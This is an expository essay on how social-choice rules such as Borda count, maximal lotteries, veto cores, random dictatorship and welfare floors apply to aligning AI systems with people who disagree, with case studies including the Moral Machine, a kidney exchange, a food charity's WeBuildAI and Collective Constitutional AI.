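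Under the same assumptions about how people choose, a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2 when η is large, which is at most about half the worst case for standard reward modelling. If each person makes only one comparison, no other rule can guarantee appreciably lower distortion. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, Nash learning has a similar guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to it.

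Adding an exact copy of a reply doesn't change a maximal lottery's probabilities for the other replies, but adding a near-copy can. Maximal lotteries also don't divide the chatbot's replies fairly between groups, because they always choose a reply that beats every other. Among the 100 annotators, the direct answer wins both its contests by 51 to 49, so the chatbot will always give it, and the 49 people who voted against it will always get the reply they like least.

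Because the votes determine the probabilities, this lottery avoids Estlund's objection to flipping a coin, which is that it gives people no influence. A stronger objection to using chance arises when one of the replies is dangerous. If a reply explains how to make a poison, even a probability of 1/11 is far too high, and the developer should remove that reply before anyone votes. When all the replies are acceptable, a lottery has the advantage of not implying that the group agreed on one of them.

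### What the theorems leave open

Commercial reward models don't fit the assumptions of these theorems closely. The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data about each prompt, but OpenAI showed most of InstructGPT's comparisons to only one contractor, so there was usually no majority to take. The theorems on linear models hold the features fixed, but developers often train them along with the rest of the model. Large neural networks are far more complex than the small ones Hollender and Kraiczy studied. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. We therefore know these failures are possible, but not how often they affect what a chatbot tells its users.

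The Borda result still gives a useful first guess about what a developer's method does when people disagree. But to tell which rule a particular system approximates, we would need to know which replies its raters compared, how many people judged each pair and whether the developer kept only the majority's choice.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the rule explicit. In one version, several people rank the replies to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings with a rule it chose openly before training the reward model. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a reply, then combines the predicted ratings for a representative sample of people. The first version needs more raters for each prompt, and the second depends on accurate predictions. Neither guarantees that the reward model or the chatbot will follow the rule exactly,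 but both would let people see and debate a rule that would otherwise be hidden in a loss function.

A developer with rankings like those from the Habermas Machine can also check how much the choice of rule matters by applying several rules to each question and seeing where the winners differ. If every rule produces the same winner, few people will care which one the developer used. If the winners differ, as they do for the 23 voters, the developer needs to be able to justify its choice to someone whose preferred reply would have won under another rule.

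## Protecting minorities and preventing strategic answers

Suppose a company lets its users vote on 100 questions about how a chatbot should answer, and the same 60% outvote the same 40% every time. Everyone's votes counted equally, but the chatbot behaves as it would if the 40% had never voted. One reason for losers to accept a vote is that they had as much influence as anyone else. That reason is convincing to people who win some votes and lose others, but much less convincing to a group that has lost all 100.

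Averaging people's views looks like a fairer compromise. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed it in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) for dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. Their method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed, then averages the weights across people. The car would choose the outcome that scores higher under these averages.

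Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what a minority gets from this method. To keep the analysis simple, they imagined two groups whose members all agree with one another. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction, groups at 90° disagree about half of all cases and groups at 180° disagree about all of them. The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results when everyone is honest:

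| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes. It wins fewer as the groups move further apart, because their opposing weights cancel out and leave mostly the majority's.

### Helping whoever does worst

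A developer can also look directly at how well each person fares. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares a person's welfare with what she would get if the system chose between two replies by tossing a coin.

In an invented case, a chatbot gets two kinds of question equally often, and a majority of 70 people and a minority of 30 disagree about how it should answer each kind. Each member of the majority gains 1 point from getting the reply they want on the first kind and 3 points on the second. Each member of the minority gains 2 points from getting the reply they want on either kind.

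| Rule | Majority's reply, first kind | Majority's reply, second kind | Welfare of each of the 70 | Welfare of each of the 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| A random person decides each question | 70% | 70% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Highest average with nobody below 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Highest welfare for the worst off | 0% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

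The *max-min* rule, in the last row, makes the welfare of the worst-off person as high as possible. It protects the minority best, but it halves the average. A floor of zero lowers the average by only an eighth, because it decides in the minority's favor the questions that the majority cares less about. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In this case, counting each member of the minority as 1.2 people is enough.

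The floor lowers the average only a little here, and only because the two groups care about different things. If the chatbot got only the second kind of question, it would have to toss a coin every time to keep the minority at zero, and the average would fall from 0.75 to 0. A developer can set a lower floor, for example by letting each person lose at most 5% of their maximum possible gain. It can also set a floor for a group's average, though some members of the group may still do badly.

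Max-min also requires comparing one person's points with another's, so someone who dislikes almost every reply could determine the result for everybody. Checking a floor of zero doesn't require this comparison, because whether a person does worse than a coin toss doesn't depend on how large her points are.

### Giving each group a share

When a chatbot can give more than one answer, some of its replies can reflect a group's views even if that group is outvoted. Ordinary training tends to work against this. Halpern and colleagues describe *preference collapse*, in which strong training against a reward model concentrates the chatbot's replies on a few favoured answers and amplifies the majority's views.

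*Generative social choice* aims for a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. A language model writes statements that a group might share and predicts how much each person would agree with them, so nobody has to fix the options in advance. A voting rule then picks the list. Suppose 100 people need a list of five statements on assisted dying, and 60 share one outlook while 40 share another. The five most popular statements could all express the view of the 60. A proportional rule, like the one for choosing among simulated people, gives a like-minded group one place for every 20 members, so the larger group gets three and the smaller two. One simple method finds the statement that some group of 20 likes best, adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

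A group of 15 isn't guaranteed a place on the list unless others join it. A longer list would represent smaller groups but take longer to read. The larger drawback is that a list doesn't make the decision. That is fine for a chatbot explaining what people think about assisted dying, but a hospital with one kidney and five patients has to choose who gets it.

A developer could instead train several models. Halpern and colleagues report that the usual approach sorts raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fits a reward model to each group. Another method fits a small set of reward models without sorting people, so that the share of models scoring one reply above another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 30% of people prefer A to B, about 30% of the models should score A higher. The chatbot can show replies from several models, use the one closest to the user's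 stated views, or pick one at random each time.

This approach could extend to a personal model for each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal models could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Separate models also can't settle disputes about effects on other people. For example, if each passenger in a self-driving fleet had a personal default speed, nearby residents would still breathe the exhaust.

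### Vetoes and collective consent

With a share of the answers, a group can be heard, but it can't stop an answer that it finds intolerable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules that would let it do so. They ask which options a society should consent to, given how each person ranks the options and which ones she accepts. The result is a set of permitted options, from which somebody chooses later. They give three reasons to exclude an option:

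- too few people accept it (*sufficient support*);
- it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority (*minority protection*);
- a clearly better option is available.

A threshold, such as permitting every option that at least half the voters accept, deals with the first reason. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that decide on each option independently of the others, treat voters and options equally, and never exclude an option because someone new accepts it. But a threshold treats a scattered 30% who mildly dislike an option the same as a united 30% who think it is the worst of all.

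For minority protection, they propose the *Disapproval Veto Core*, which adapts an idea that Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Let *n* be the number of voters, and let *B*<sub>S</sub>(*c*) be the set of options that every member of group *S* prefers to option *c*. The group can block *c* if none of its members accepts *c* and

$$\mu(B_S(c))>1-\frac{|S|}{n}$$

where μ is the share of all the options that belong to the set. The core consists of every option that no group can block.

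Suppose there are ten voters and ten options, and three of the voters share a ranking. The right-hand side is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, so the three can block an option that none of them accepts if they prefer more than a 0.7 share of the options to it. They prefer nine options to their last choice (a share of 0.9), eight to their second-worst (0.8), and seven to their third-worst (0.7). They can therefore block their two worst options, and the other seven voters can't overrule them. If one of the three finds the second-worst option acceptable, they can't block it, because the other two would need a share above 0.8.

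This rule also makes exclusions easy to explain, since anyone can point to the group that blocked an option. But objectors who disagree about what would be better can't combine their vetoes, so an option that hardly anyone accepts may remain in the core.

Dong and colleagues fix this with the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*, which replaces *n* in the formula with the number of people who accept the option. If the other seven voters all accept an option, the right-hand side becomes 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, and the three can block their four worst options instead of two. Any option that fewer than half the voters accept is excluded. Small groups gain very little. For example, five people in 100 can veto 5.3% of the options instead of 5%.

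The third reason for excluding an option applies most clearly when there is an option that everyone accepts. Dong and colleagues would then exclude any option that even one person rejects, using a version of majority comparison that takes acceptance into account. They can apply this comparison after the vetoes.

### What the vetoes did on real and invented data

Dong and colleagues tried these rules on five datasets. In CoVal, people ranked four AI-written replies to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag replies as unacceptable. The other datasets were 600 computer-generated elections, nine surveys about political elections, 60 cases built from a survey on kidney allocation, and 60 built from Moral Machine data. The table shows, for two of the datasets, how many cases had at least one permitted option that violated a principle.

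| Rule | CoVal: under half accept it | CoVal: a minority should be able to block it | Kidneys: under half accept it | Kidneys: a minority should be able to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 of 319 | 50 | 0 of 60 | 37 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 52 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions, so only the other rules' failure rates are informative. In the political surveys, the Disapproval Veto Core typically permitted some candidate whom only about 4% of voters accepted. The approval-weighted version permitted roughly as many options as a majority threshold, so protecting minorities did not narrow the choice much.

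Excluding inferior options greatly reduced the set of permitted options. In 175 of the CoVal cases, there was at least one reply that everyone accepted. In 132 to 154 of those cases, rules without the third principle also permitted a reply that someone had rejected. In the kidney cases, adding the third principle often left only one or two of the 100 patients.

Some of these figures depend on how the researchers defined acceptance. Flagging was optional in CoVal, so some apparent agreement may only be a lack of objections. In the kidney cases, no voter said which patients were acceptable, so the researchers counted a voter as accepting any patient who got a positive score from that voter's weights.

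Strong vetoes can also leave nothing to choose from. Moulin showed that this risk arises when a group's veto power exceeds its share of the voters, as it does in the approval-weighted version. Suppose 51 people accept only reply A and 49 accept only reply B. The majority blocks B, and the 49 can block A because 49/51 is well above one half. The chatbot has to do something when a user asks the question, so whoever chooses the fallback makes the decision. The Disapproval Veto Core would permit A.

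### When honesty doesn't pay

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, but a veto gives them a reason not to. If one of the three voters accepts the group's second-worst option, she can veto it by claiming that she finds it unacceptable. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result she truly prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report.

The Borda count isn't strategyproof. Among the 100 annotators who ranked three replies about assisted dying, the hedged answer won because the 51 who wanted the direct answer ranked the hedged one second, ahead of the refusal. If those 51 falsely rank it last, the direct answer wins with 102 points, against 100 for the refusal and 98 for the hedged answer. The other 49 like the direct answer least, so three of them might respond by ranking the refusal first. The refusal then wins with 103 points, although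 all 100 people prefer the hedged answer.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that nearly every voting rule sometimes lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences. Their result, the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, applies to rules that let voters submit any ranking, always pick exactly one winner without using chance, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

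The theorem shows that in at least one situation someone can gain by lying, but not how common such situations are. To succeed in the example, the 51 need a good idea of how the others will vote. Paid raters who will never use the chatbot may also not care who wins. The risk is greater when a known group has a lot at stake. The theorem also suggests ways to avoid the problem: a rule can use chance, offer only two alternatives at a time, or apply where people's preferences have a limited form.

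Protections for the worst off are easy to exploit because they reward people for appearing to suffer. In the example of the chatbot with two kinds of question and a welfare floor of zero, one of the 30 people in the minority could falsely say that the second kind is worth 3 points to her instead of 2. To keep her stated welfare at zero, the rule would have the chatbot give the majority's reply to 83% of those questions instead of 100%. True welfare would then rise from 0 to 0.17 for everyone in the minority, including her, and fall from 0.5 to 0.25 for everyone in the majority.

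### How a majority can take everything

Averaging people's weights mainly rewards exaggeration by the majority. Suppose 70% of people want a self-driving car to save as many people as possible and don't care who was obeying the law, while 30% care only about sparing people who were obeying it. The honest weights on these two features are (1, 0) for the majority and (0, 1) for the minority, so the average is (0.7, 0.3). The average is about 23° from the majority's weights, and the two groups are 90° apart, so the minority gets its way in 26% of the cases where the groups disagree.

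In the model that Feffer and colleagues use, every report has the same length, so nobody can claim to care more. But the majority can claim to oppose what the minority wants. If its members report (0.90, −0.43), as though they would rather sacrifice people who obey the law, the average becomes (0.63, 0), so the car ignores the law completely and the majority wins every dispute.

The minority can do no better against this report than to answer honestly. If the minority alone exaggerated, its share of disputes would rise from 26% to just 28%. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's report in this way. Whenever there is a pair of reports that neither group wants to change, the majority gets its way in every case. If the groups are nearly opposed, there may be no such pair, and then at least one group always has a reason to change its report. For a minority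 of 30%, this happens at angles of about 155° or more.

They also argue informally that members of a group needn't coordinate, as long as each person knows the size of the groups and the direction of the average. The argument assumes that everyone calculates their own advantage, but one report among 1.3 million hardly moves the average, so most people would have little reason to bother. The result is more worrying for a small panel, or for a campaign that tells its supporters what to answer.

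Replacing the average with a *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the middle value of everyone's weights for each feature, prevents any one person from gaining by overstating her weights. A coordinated group can sometimes still gain this way. In this model, the median also gives the minority no influence on the result, because the middle person always belongs to the majority. Feffer and colleagues point out that this is arguably worse than averaging, since the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

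Under *random dictatorship*, a lottery selects one person, whose preference decides the outcome. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's answer matters only if she is drawn, and then a truthful answer gets her the outcome she prefers. The 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. If the operator drew one person for the whole fleet, the minority would have a 70% chance of winning no disputes. Drawing someone new for each case avoids this, but two identical accidents could then end differently. Gibbard called such rules "unattractive" because they leave too much to chance.

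### A few people who answer many times

Wojtowicz and colleagues add to random dictatorship the condition that each person's chance of being drawn must not depend on what she reports. Many systems that learn from their users do not meet a similar condition, because people who contribute more have more influence.

The best-known example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day, after some users had taught it to post abuse. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Getting people to answer honestly wouldn't have solved this problem. Some of those users may really have wanted an abusive chatbot, and they got one by sending so many messages.

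Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users send it 200 messages each, while the other 980 send three each. If the chatbot learns equally from every message, those 20 users, 2% of the total, supply 58% of what it learns from. The developer can reduce the 20 users' influence to 2% by averaging each person's messages and then counting every person equally. But this works only if the developer can tell people apart. If each of the 20 opens 50 accounts, they control just over half of the accounts.

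Paid rating has a milder form of the same weakness, since a rater who judges 1,500 comparisons influences the reward model far more than one who judges 15. Capping each person's influence has a drawback when the most active contributors are also the best informed, such as patients who use a medical chatbot every day.

### Choosing in impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a way to compare all these rules, assuming that people have *linear utility*, which means that each person values a reply by adding up its weighted features, as in the example of the two towns. The features can include squares or combinations of simpler features, so the assumption is less strict than it sounds.

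Take a question *z* with two possible replies. Let α<sub>z</sub> list how the replies differ in each feature, and let *p*<sub>z</sub> be the probability that the model gives the first one. The model's *impact* is

$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

averaged over the questions it will face. It records how much of each feature the model delivers compared with a coin toss. If θ<sub>n</sub> lists person *n*'s weights, her welfare is

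$$U_n=\theta_n\cdot\psi$$

In the earlier case, we can treat the majority's reply to each kind of question as a feature. The majority's weights are then (1, 3) and the minority's are (−2, −2). A model that always gives the majority's reply has an impact of (¼, ¼). This gives each member of the majority ¼ + ¾ = 1 and each member of the minority −½ − ½ = −1, as in the table. Each possible model behavior corresponds to a point in a square with corners at (±¼, ±¼). With more questions, the square becomes a shape with more sides, called the *impact space*.

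This makes the developer's problem much simpler, because people's welfare depends linearly on a model's impact but in complicated ways on its parameters. Choosing a model means choosing a point in the shape, and a floor on someone's welfare cuts off part of the shape along a straight line. In the linear model, some setting of the parameters produces each point inside the shape, so the developer can build one model whose impact equals the average result of a random dictatorship. Here that impact is (0.1, 0.1), which a model achieves by giving the majority's reply 70% of the time.

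The framework also gives a family of strategyproof rules. Each person says which of the two replies she prefers for each question, and the developer settles each question separately, using any rule that follows a unanimous vote and never makes a reply less likely because someone votes for it. A person's welfare is a sum over the questions, and her vote on one question affects only that part of the sum, so she does best by voting honestly on each. Majority voting meets these conditions. So does giving each reply with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which has the same average impact as random dictatorship.

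This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because linear utility rules out many preferences that people could have. A person's preference on one question can't depend on what the chatbot does on another. Suppose a user mainly wants a chatbot to treat jokes about two religions alike, whether it allows both or refuses both. If the only features describe each reply by itself, no set of weights can represent that preference, so the guarantee doesn't cover her.

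Because these rules ignore how strongly people feel, they resist exaggeration but can lose a lot of welfare. If 90 people mildly prefer a reply that seriously harms the other 10, a random dictatorship will choose that reply 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

Ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in the special case where raters always choose the reply they prefer and the training questions match those that users ask. The chatbot's impact is then the same as if a random rater had answered each question. Real raters are less consistent when they have only a slight preference. A rater who picks her favourite 73% of the time could gain by picking it every time, as though she felt strongly. In the model, a rater always gains by claiming a stronger preference, however much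 she already exaggerates.

### Who gained and lost on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from real choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot replies and the Moral Machine's accidents. The next table shows how much average welfare a random dictatorship lost compared with the rule that maximises it. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question. A margin of 0.66 means a typical split of 83% to 17%.

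| Data | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot replies (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Preventing strategic answers caused the smallest losses where people agreed most. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much. The severe losses that are possible under the theory did not occur in any of the four datasets.

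Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data did worse than a coin toss under the rule that maximises the average, under ordinary RLHF and under random dictatorship. When people's choices were highly consistent, random dictatorship produced the smallest differences between people of these three rules, but also the lowest average.

Floors prevented anyone from falling below the chosen level, but the average fell as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people with unusual preferences. Including any one of them made nearly everyone else worse off, because the floor had to accommodate that person too. This makes false reports a more serious problem, because a developer can't easily tell a person with rare needs from one who is exaggerating.

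How far we can trust these results depends on how well the estimated weights describe people. In tests on choices not used to fit it, the linear model correctly predicted 88% of choices about kidneys, about 80% about food donations and 75% about chatbot replies. Adding squared features slightly improved the kidney predictions and changed the welfare results by about 1%. For the Moral Machine, the linear model was right 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. Errors in the weights could make people seem to disagree more than they do, so the 41.8% loss may be an overestimate.

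## What happened when developers consulted people

Researchers and companies have consulted people about how AI systems should behave. The five consultations below differed in who had standing, who was asked and how, how the answers were combined, and who made the final decision. They also produced different kinds of evidence. A consultation can change a system's behaviour or please its participants without giving anyone else a reason to accept the result.

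### Letting models of people vote

A charity can't hold a vote every time a shop offers it a crate of bread, and a car with failed brakes has even less time. *Virtual democracy* gets around this by letting a model of each person vote on new cases. It has four steps:

1. *Collect comparisons.* Each person chooses between pairs of options, usually a few dozen times.
2. *Fit a model for each person.* The model finds the weights on features such as distance or need that best predict that person's choices.
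3. *Let the models vote.* When a new case comes up, each model scores the options and ranks them.
4. *Apply a rule.* A voting rule, such as the Borda count, turns the rankings into a decision.

Suppose a charity has one load of food and three possible recipients. A driver's model subtracts 1 point for every ten minutes of travel and adds 0.2 points for every ten percentage points of poverty in the area the recipient serves. A pantry worker's model subtracts 0.2 and adds 1, and a manager's subtracts 1 and adds 0.9.

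| Recipient | Travel time | Poverty rate | Driver's model | Pantry worker's model | Manager's model | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 minutes | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 2 |
| Q | 20 minutes | 30% | −1.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 4 |
| R | 40 minutes | 50% | −3.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 3 |

Q gets the food, although only the manager's model ranks it first. The three people never see this case, so the decision reflects their views only if their models are accurate.

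### The Moral Machine voting system

The averaging method described earlier comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which applies it to accidents from the Moral Machine website. The site showed each visitor 13 dilemmas per session. Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types, such as "female doctor" or "dog". They fitted a model for each visitor, but collecting votes from 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so they averaged the models in advance.

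Averaging can produce a different winner from voting. Suppose the pantry worker in the food example answered so consistently that her fitted weights were three times as large. Her model would rank the recipients in the same order, so Q would still win the Borda count. But R would have the highest average score, about 3.4, compared with 2.4 for Q. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people whose choices are more consistent. Feffer and colleagues showed that it can also give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions.

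Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules would pick the same winner from the average model, the option with the highest score. The three rules in the earlier example gave three different winners, but the average model rules out that kind of conflict because it treats people's disagreements as random variation around a single set of weights. The averaging has already settled how to combine people's views, so the voting rule no longer matters.

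In a test on 3,000 cases, the average model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging made little difference, but the test didn't measure whether the individual models represented the people. Each visitor had made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 20 voters, even with 30 comparisons per voter, the method picked the right winner only 84.3% of the time. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, which is plausible for random mistakes but not for mistakes that many visitors share.

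The visitors chose themselves, and nobody had authorised them to represent other road users. The website's original purpose was to study how people judge these accidents. The researchers realised only later that they could use the answers to automate decisions, and then called the visitors "voters". Answering a research question is not the same as agreeing to vote, so it is hard to see how this procedure could bind anyone, including the visitors.

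*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that using the data to judge a car's decisions treats survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues can reply that ethicists don't agree on the right principles, so society's view is the best approximation available. That is a reason to consult society, but self-selected website visitors are a poor substitute for it. The researchers presented their system as a proof of concept, meant only for cases where a car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do. They also questioned whether it should consider features such as gender and profession.

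### Public weights for a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues asked the public for help with a narrower decision. In a kidney exchange, there can be several ways to arrange the largest possible number of transplants. If one patient-donor pair can swap with either of two others, for example, each swap provides two kidneys but leaves a different patient without one. Ordinary software picks whichever solution it happens to find. The researchers used the public's answers only to break such ties. They had not asked anyone whether to help one favoured patient instead of two others, so they thought it would be wrong to use the answers to decide that.

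They recruited people through Mechanical Turk. First, 100 people each listed four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty said it should consider age, which the instructions had given as an example. There were 53 responses in favour of considering health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 in favour of considering general health.

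The researchers gave each of these three attributes two possible values, which made eight types of patient. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people then judged all 28 possible pairs.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a weight of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission got 0.003. Because everyone judged every pair, the weights rank the eight types in the same order as the voting method known as the Borda count would, although Noothigattu and colleagues say that no voting takes place in this method.

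Noothigattu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the size of the weights. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. But the sizes hardly mattered in this project. When Freedman and colleagues kept the order but replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated exchange matched each type of patient about as often as before.

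The order substantially changed which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of a five-year period, the ordinary algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight types alike, while the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the difference affected pairs who were already hard to match, such as those whose patient had blood type O.

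The researchers advise against using these weights in a real exchange because Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public and had no expert advice on questions such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The researchers also say that patients, donors and surgeons should take part. The inconsistent answers in the later kidney studies are another reason for caution. The project shows that public views could affect who gets a kidney without reducing the number of transplants, but no exchange had agreed to follow the result.

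### A food charity and its stakeholders

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. 20% of the organisations received 70% of the food. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project to build an algorithm that would recommend recipients. The main conflict was between need and distance, because donors are often in wealthier areas and volunteers have to drive the food to recipients.

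The project gave standing to the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, but did not include the people who eat the food. The researchers explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. All three employees who oversaw the matching took part, and the other participants answered an email from the charity. There were 23 participants in total, counting one couple as a single participant, and all but one were white.

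Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients while explaining their thinking, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Some participants then wrote their own scoring rules, saw where these disagreed with the fitted model, and chose the one that represented them better. Lee and colleagues report that ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. One man chose his own rules because he thought policy should be based on principles, even though they predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the fitted model predicted 90%.

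How people were asked also affected what they said. One employee gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but focused on practical matters such as travel time when she compared pairs. Asking her both ways let her see the conflict and decide which model should vote for her. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

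The algorithm combined the models' rankings with a Borda count. All but one participant thought people's influence should depend on their role, so the researchers averaged the weights the participants proposed and divided each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Share of the vote | Participants | Share for each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
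| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

Nearly everyone gave the staff the most influence because the staff knew the whole operation. Donors got the least, even from themselves, because they were no longer involved once the food left their premises. These weights reflect knowledge of the service more than what people had at stake. Each employee had about five times as much influence as someone from a recipient organisation, and the people who needed the food had no vote of their own.

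The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018.

| | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations for the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

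In a simulation where the algorithm made every choice, it spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without increasing the distance it travelled. In the system the researchers designed, however, a dispatcher sees the top 12 recommendations and how each group ranked them, then makes the final decision. A dispatcher who often chose familiar organisations could lose much of the improvement. The researchers planned to test the system in daily use next.

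In interviews, every participant said that the project's openness and its inclusion of several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight also became more sympathetic to the charity, in some cases because they had found the decisions difficult to make themselves. They were mostly glad that a person would still have the final say.

One volunteer called the algorithm fair because people had created it together, but she trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. Another participant thought the algorithm was fair because he had got to know and trust the researchers. That kind of trust gives people who never met the researchers little reason to accept the result.

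### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI, after having problems with the data in a pilot that included them.

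Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with, or pass on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start, and each participant normally had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275. Some of these decisions required judgment. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model they were training had no way to report anything, but a participant might have wanted the developer to give it that ability.

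Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement *s*:

$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 77% support overall but a score of 0.38. A statement that 75% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but a score of 0.56, so it ranks higher.

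The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the same number from the top of the public's list, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, or about 85% agreement in each group if both groups agreed equally. The level of agreement the public's principles needed therefore depended on how many ideas Anthropic's own constitution contained.

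*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description is misleading for the two groups, because either could block a statement if more than about 28% of its members didn't agree with it. It is more accurate for a minority spread across both groups. If a religious minority makes up 10% of each group and everyone else supports a statement, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and qualifies, even if every member of the minority objects.

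The votes determined which principles to include, but not how much weight to give each one. The researchers combined similar statements by hand so that repeated ideas wouldn't get extra weight. They mention that they could instead have used higher-scoring principles more often during training.

They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its commercial chatbot, Claude. The two performed about equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing to answer.

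This is good evidence that the choice of constitution affected a working model. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed the participants' principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The participants had also voted only on statements, not on the model's answers.

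The researchers told participants in the instructions that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot, and then trained one. But the researchers chose the opening statements, the filters, the scoring method and the cut-off. The participants influenced an experimental model but had no power to make Anthropic change Claude.

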